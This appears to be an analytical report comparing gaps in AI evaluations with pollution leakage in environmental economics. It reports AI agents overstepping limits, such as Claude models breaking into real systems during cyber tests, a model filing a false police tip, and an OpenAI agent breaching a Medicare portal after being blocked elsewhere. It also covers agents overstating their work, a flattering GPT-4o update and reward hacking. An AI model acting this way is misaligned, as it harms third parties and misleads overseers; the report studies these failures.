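Writing more code also does not guarantee that users get more from it. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Tools that suggest code as the developer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently raised it to 180%. But developers using AI produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases than those without it.

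Comparing 180% with 30% overstates the drop-off. The researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for the independent agents, which cannot release software directly, so the fairer comparison is probably between 140% and 30%. That gap is still large, and the researchers attribute it to the human steps between writing code and releasing it, which had not changed.

The number of new apps in four popular app stores has also grown since early 2025, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Counting new apps overstates a benefit here but does not hide a harm, because an app that nobody downloads wastes its maker's effort without hurting any user.

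Automated tests can overstate usefulness in a similar way. When maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed a common benchmark's tests, they would have rejected about half, even after the results were adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgements. The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, and newer models may do better than those tested, which date from 2024 and 2025.

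If developers had raised test scores by sacrificing other qualities that maintainers want, the gap between test scores and the maintainers' acceptance rate should have widened as scores rose. Test scores did rise almost 10 percentage points a year faster than the acceptance rate, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only about four points a year, with a very wide margin of error. The gap is therefore better evidence that the tests left out some qualities maintainers want than that optimization reduced those qualities.

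Some tests are instead too strict. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, notes that programmers often write tests to check one specific change. Such a test can reject code that solves the same problem in a different way, so a low score may also misrepresent how useful a model's code is.

### Harm to people outside the task

An AI agent can also affect third parties, who have no reason to expect its actions and may not find out about them for months. Some recent cases happened during tests of agents' capabilities.

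The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute deliberately gave the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. The model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, which a score for retrieving the data would not show.

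Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did. That search missed some tests with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including some from training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

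Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a useful estimate of how often models behave this way, because a model with no internet access cannot break into an outsider's system, however reckless it is. In the British test, which gave every model run access, models took unsanctioned actions 21% of the time. That rate is not a useful estimate either, because hacking exercises are far from typical use.

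The models' belief that they were in a simulation explains only part of their behaviour. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but still took offensive actions. In some of the original incidents, however, the models tried to stop the task.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault resembles the behaviour in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where a system sacrifices whatever its measure omits. The four accidental cases also fit this pattern, since the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises.

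Even so, the incidents don't show that optimization displaced harm. Anthropic's account doesn't compare models under more and less pressure to succeed, and harm inside the tests didn't fall as harm outside them rose. In the exercises, the models also had instructions to carry out cyberattacks, and Anthropic thinks they would be unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use.

### False tips and breached portals

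More ordinary tasks have led to milder incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access restriction or fee, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic says the incidents it has identified had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. The search of 481 million transcripts found no further severe incidents, but it doesn't rule out many smaller ones.

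In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July 2026 the model filled out a form there, saying it might have information about a real case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. They learned about it from Anthropic in October, more than 11 weeks later.

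This is uncounted harm, or at least a risk of it. A false tip could have wasted detectives' time or raised a family's hopes, and a spam filter, rather than the task's design, prevented that. But submitting the form was one way to do what Anthropic had asked, and there is no evidence that training models to complete more tasks has made false tips more common.

Anthropic attributes most of the unintended actions to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation is closer to displacement, because the model gets its result by crossing limits that someone else set. To confirm the explanation, researchers would have to show that models with a stronger drive to finish tasks cross such limits more often.

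An incident in Australia resembles displacement in another way. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts that, on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then gained access to another agency's portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

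The agent may thus have turned to a less protected target because it was blocked elsewhere, which would parallel the pollution haven effect. But a single incident cannot show that the agent would have left the second portal alone if its first attempt had succeeded.

OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or login details. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The breach still forced the agency's analysts to investigate overnight and led the government to set up a taskforce and order a rapid review.

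OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI took about four more weeks to notify the agency. A score given when the agent finished its research could not have reflected the costs to the Australian government.

### Effects after scoring ends

Reviewing old transcripts can reveal what an agent did, but some harms develop only after people have acted on an AI system's advice or worked with it for a long time. These harms are particularly hard to find in tests before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people use AI systems in so many ways that testers cannot anticipate every failure.

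In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. Among other changes, OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in standard tests and in a small trial with users, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery.

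This episode is closer to the laboratory experiments on user feedback than the incidents involving third parties are. Training for immediate approval probably helped make the model worse in a way that OpenAI was not measuring, which would be displacement. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. It also provides little evidence about lasting harm to users, because the update lasted only a few days.

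Longer studies can detect harms that build up gradually. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes eight months of research at an American technology company with about 200 workers. AI made the employees more productive but did not reduce their work. The researchers warned that employers might expect the extra output all the time, which could lead to pressure and burnout.

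If that happened, a short productivity test would measure the gain and miss the later harm, much as an oil company's profits can exclude the cost of plugging its wells. But the warning is about a possibility, and one company is a narrow basis for predicting what would happen elsewhere. Research on employees' workloads is also weak evidence about people who turn to chatbots for advice or companionship.

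Problems with AI-written code may also appear after the measurement period ends. He, Agarwal and colleagues looked for bug fixes within two weeks of each AI-written change and found no sign of extra repairs. But software can stay in use much longer. The oldest part of the company's code dates from 2012, while AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests only towards the end of the study, in 2026. If code that nobody reviewed proves hard to maintain, the extra work may fall on the programmers who repair it years after the company met its target.

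## What the environmental findings imply for AI evaluations

Writers on AI have borrowed ideas from environmental economics. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that harms from AI often fall on third parties, and that companies will do too little to prevent harms to future generations, who cannot penalise the companies. *Algorithmic pollution* describes the harmful effects of automated decisions in welfare, policing and healthcare as a new type of social pollution.

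Paz (2025) comes closest to the idea of leakage in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, arguing that rules based on risk categories push harm towards unregulated fields, less visible companies and downstream users. For example, a company might split a high-risk system into parts that each escape the rules. In *Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation* (2026), participants in a workshop on self-driving vehicles reached the similar view that each proposed fix moved harm to other people or to a later date. But the workshop used imagined scenarios, and Paz offers no data.

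Pollution moved in some of the environmental cases but not in others, so the record doesn't support Paz's general claim that displacement is "a predictable failure mode". The differences between those cases are a better guide to where AI evaluations are likely to miss displaced harm.

### When pollution moved

Pollution moved most clearly when companies were under strong pressure to improve a measured quantity, had a cheap, unmeasured substitute, and could switch to it. All three conditions held in China's Top 1,000 programme, where officials enforced strict quotas, sister plants outside the programme made the same products, and parent companies controlled the plants both inside and outside it.

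European manufacturers faced much weaker pressure in the years that most studies cover, and moving a factory was expensive. American utilities also faced low carbon prices, but they could easily import electricity, and some leakage followed. Weak pressure can therefore cause leakage when switching costs almost nothing.

These conditions are an inference from comparing studies of different industries and countries. No study varied all three in one place.

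### Whether AI training meets the conditions

Training optimizes strongly for whatever it measures, because it repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that raises the score. How easily the model can raise its score without doing the work depends on the task. The booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment could hide an error from users more easily than it could fix one. A model that writes proofs for a computer to check line by line has fewer shortcuts.

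Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI. In their model, a system divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The evaluation drives part of the system's behaviour, and what the designer really wants drives the rest:

weight on a measured quality = evaluation's share × reward + (1 − evaluation's share) × true value

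weight on an unmeasured quality = (1 − evaluation's share) × true value

Suppose a programming model has 100 units of effort to divide between correct code and readable code. The designer values both equally, but the evaluation rewards only correctness. Each quality is worth the square root of the effort put into it, so returns diminish.

| Evaluation's share of behaviour | Effort on correctness | Effort on readability | Total value |
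|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 50% | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 90% | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, the system never puts more effort into the unmeasured qualities than the designer would choose, and usually puts in less. In this example, the resulting loss of value rises from about 5% when the evaluation drives half the behaviour to 23% when it drives nine tenths.

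The proof also compares the system with an ideal one, not with an earlier version of itself. Suppose a stronger model has 300 units of effort and the evaluation drives half its behaviour. It puts 60 units into readability, while a weaker but perfectly balanced model would put in 50. Readability improves, even though the stronger model still puts less effort into it than the ideal system would. The unmeasured water near China's river monitors likewise showed no clear sign of getting worse. Neglect of unmeasured qualities is therefore easier to predict than leakage, which requires training to make those qualities worse.

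### Agents and developers

An AI agent cannot shift harm onto outsiders without tools. For example, a chatbot that can only answer questions cannot submit a false tip to the police.

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested 16 models as agents in nine simulated apps. They ran each task in its original form and again with everyday hazards, such as an email from a friend who wants to change the user's instructions, or a tool that fails without showing whether the action took effect. With all the hazards present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Claude Fable 5.1's success rate fell from 96.6% to 56.0%.

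The share of runs in which agents overstated what they had done rose from 27.4% to 61.4%, but the share of failed tasks also rose about 2.2-fold, from 30.5% to 68.7%. The agents may have had more failures to misreport without being more inclined to misreport each one. The overstatements could still be displacement, since a false report is easier to produce than finished work. Testing for displacement would require varying the pressure to finish, whereas Lia and Dipta varied the difficulty of the surroundings.

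The conditions hold most clearly when developers decide what to publish. High scores attract customers and investors, and a developer can leave a test out of its report without penalty. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) searched 186 reports that developers issued with new models, and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, for evaluations of bias, privacy, environmental impact and four other social effects. Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and its coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. In interviews, developers indicated that such disclosures had low priority unless they helped with sales or legal compliance.

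A developer that stops publishing its energy use may be using more energy or less, so less reporting does not mean more harm. The closest environmental parallel is companies selling polluting plants, which improved their ratings while total pollution stayed about the same.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from, so researchers can subtract a rise in one country from a cut in another. AI harms have no common unit, so evaluators cannot add a reviewer's lost hour, a false police tip and a leaked medical record into a meaningful total.

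Some AI harms are also much harder to measure than others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that utilities already record how much electricity and water their customers use, while the effect of AI on artists' incomes is spread across many people and hard to trace. A leakage rate therefore makes sense only within one kind of harm. Across different kinds, research on local pollution is a better model. Tanaka and colleagues, for instance, reported the harm to babies in Mexico without offsetting it against cleaner American air.

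Intent also differs, because companies choose to move production, while training can select behaviour that nobody chose. Wang and Huang's proof requires only that a system act as if it were maximising something. The difference affects remedies, since a fine may change what a developer does but will not deter a model. It matters less for measurement, where emissions that rise because fuel gets cheaper are counted as leakage even though nobody intends them.

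Harm can also move faster in AI, because a model's behaviour can change within a single training run, while a new steelworks takes years to build. High relocation costs may be a large part of why studies of European manufacturing have found little leakage, so those findings are less reassuring about AI. Electricity is a closer parallel because generation can shift quickly between existing plants on connected grids.

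### Testing the whole system

The design lessons below are inferences from pollution research. AI studies illustrate several of them, but none has tested whether adopting the lessons would reduce harm.

An AI evaluation can score a whole service instead of one model, much as a cap on a whole Chinese conglomerate would have covered its sister plants. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of stress. Each part may have worked as its maker intended, so testing the language model alone would not reveal the problem.

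*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that code changes written by people merged faster when GitHub's AI code reviewer reviewed them. But maintainers' workload rose relative to projects without the tool, and bots submitted more and larger changes. People also submitted more changes at first, but later submitted fewer than people in the comparison projects. An evaluation of the review step alone would have recorded only the faster merging.

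A score for the whole system cannot show which part caused a failure. Neumann and Singh therefore want whole-system audits to supplement tests of individual models.

### Measuring where the harm arrives

Researchers found the harm from exported batteries by studying births near the Mexican recycling plants. The equivalent for AI is to measure outcomes for the people who receive a system's output.

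This takes some care, because recipients disagree with one another. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, the open-source maintainers who would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes also reviewed human-written ones, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, although their projects had already adopted all of them. METR used this baseline to separate the AI models' shortcomings from the maintainers' inconsistency.

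An independent second measure can also catch what the main one misses, as satellites did on the days when American air monitors were off. Lia and Dipta graded every agent run twice. The original grader checked whether the agent had completed the task, and a second one searched databases and activity logs for problems such as irreversible changes outside the task. A run could pass the original grader and still have a serious problem.

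A second measure stays independent only while developers keep it out of training, so if they train on it, evaluators need a third. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot, for example, hid the error in a new way once another model was filtering its training data.

### Changing the test

Evaluators can avoid the weakness of the American air monitors' published calendar by testing at unannounced times, including during ordinary use, and by changing the tasks.

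Keeping test questions secret is a common form of this, but it may not be enough, because secrecy cannot correct a test that gives credit for the wrong things. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers, and compared each test's published scores with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the test matched best. Keeping both the questions and their weighting private narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few, depending on which skills the private version gave more credit for.

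The researchers built a mismatch between tests and customers' needs into the simulation, so the existence of a gap is not a finding. They present the results as hypotheses to check against real markets.

### Paying for later harm

An AI equivalent of Texas's insurance rule for drillers would need someone to look for later harm and someone to pay for it. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a review of how researchers test systems that generate text, says that safety evaluation will almost certainly require monitoring these systems after release.

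*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a company deciding how widely to use AI that attackers might compromise:

total expected damage = (1 + outsiders' loss per dollar of the company's loss) × chance of a breach × company's loss

Suppose wider use of AI agents would earn a company $80,000 but create a 5% chance of a breach that would cost the company $1 million and outsiders $2 million. The company expects to lose $50,000 from a breach, so it goes ahead. Including outsiders' losses, the expected damage is $150,000, so society loses $70,000 on average. If the company had to insure outsiders' losses for about $100,000, it would no longer profit from wider use. Texan insurers could set premiums using drillers' safety records, but insurers have much less experience with AI agents.

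Any such charge also has a limited scope. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that a tax on electricity or water could lead companies to move their computing to places with lower taxes. Tax credits for meeting safety benchmarks could encourage companies to game the benchmarks.

### An invented leakage rate for a coding assistant

AI evaluations can report a net effect and so avoid the mistake of the Chinese officials who counted only the regulated firms' savings. The invented figures below show the hours a software team spends on 100 code changes, with and without an AI assistant.

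| Hours per 100 changes | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 400 | 300 | −100 |
| Reviewing code | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Repairing faults in the next six months | 40 | 65 | +25 |
| Total | 540 | 495 | −45 |

leakage rate = (30 + 25) ÷ 100 = 55%

A test that timed only the authors would show a saving of 100 hours. Counting reviewers' time reduces the saving to 70 hours, and counting later repairs reduces it to 45. The assistant is still worth having, but it saves less than half the time that the test would show.

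The result depends on the baseline, as it does for emissions. Suppose the assistant leads the team to make 150 changes instead of 100. Authors now spend 450 hours, up from 400, so comparing monthly totals would show no saving. But those 150 changes would have taken authors 600 hours without the assistant. The evaluator should compare the same amount of work, ideally by assigning the assistant to some teams at random.

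The leakage rate also depends on what each hour of work costs. If an author's hour costs $80, and an hour of reviewing or repair costs $120 because senior staff do that work, the assistant saves $8,000 and adds $6,600 in costs, a leakage rate of about 83%.

In a survey with 239 valid responses, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that most respondents reported having more code changes to review and regarded low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a source of pressure. The survey recorded reviewers' perceptions and did not measure the hours they spent.

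Measuring reviewers' hours can also miss leakage. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, reviewers coped partly by approving more changes without comment. If the reviewers in the invented example did the same, their hours might not rise, and any faults they missed could reach the software's users. An evaluator should therefore publish what the figure excludes, such as security flaws and users' lost time.

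Others can use such a list to see where to look for the missing harm, though the list does not measure it. Tata's supplier figures revealed emissions that Britain's territorial total openly excludes. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) proposes a similar step for AI, extending scope 3 reporting to the environmental effects of how customers use AI systems.

### Cost, responsibility and scale

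Wide evaluations are slow and expensive, and Wang and Huang's model suggests that the problem will grow as agents get more tools. An evaluator has to check how an agent uses each tool and each pair of tools. That takes 15 checks for five tools, which form 10 pairs, and 210 checks for 20 tools, which form 190 pairs. An evaluator who can make at most three checks per tool would cover everything in the smaller system but only 29% of the larger one.

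Evaluators need fewer checks if few tools affect one another. If only a tenth of the pairs interact, the larger system needs 39 checks, which is within the evaluator's budget of 60. Evaluators can also start where harm could move most easily, as China could have done by covering the regulated firms' affiliates. Sampling also saves money, and it works better when nobody can predict the schedule.

Another objection is that developers cannot answer for every later use of a model. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers of general-purpose models often know little about particular applications, and Neumann and Singh observe that each company in a chain usually sees only the part it manages.

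This is a good reason to divide the work. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarises a proposal by Weidinger and colleagues to distinguish tests of a model's capabilities, studies of people using it, and assessments of its effects on society. Developers are best placed to run the capability tests, businesses that offer the model to customers could study how people use it, and governments and independent researchers could assess the wider effects. Developers would still have to supply information that only they hold, such as where their training data came from.

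Europe's carbon border adjustment applies default values when importers do not report actual emissions. Similarly, a business that did not report how its AI system affected people could receive a cautious default rating. This would encourage reporting but might penalise small businesses that cannot afford to collect the data.

European manufacturers faced a carbon price for years, and the best studies found little leakage. This is the hardest objection to answer for the view that optimization moves harm outside what is measured. By one estimate, leakage among multinationals could account for at most about 14% of their emissions cut in Europe. If AI evaluations worked equally well, at least about 86% of the measured improvement would be real.

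The limited leakage found in Europe is a strong argument against assuming that every higher evaluation score comes with an equal unmeasured harm. It is weaker evidence that AI training will move little harm outside what evaluations measure, because training has no close equivalent of the low carbon prices, free permits and relocation costs that may have limited leakage in Europe. Where substitution was easier, as in California's electricity market, estimated leakage was much higher.

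Developers could also exaggerate leakage to escape scrutiny, just as manufacturers seeking free emissions permits had reason to exaggerate the risk that they would leave Europe. If a coding evaluation has a leakage rate of 20%, the evaluator should add reviewers' hours to the test rather than abandon it.
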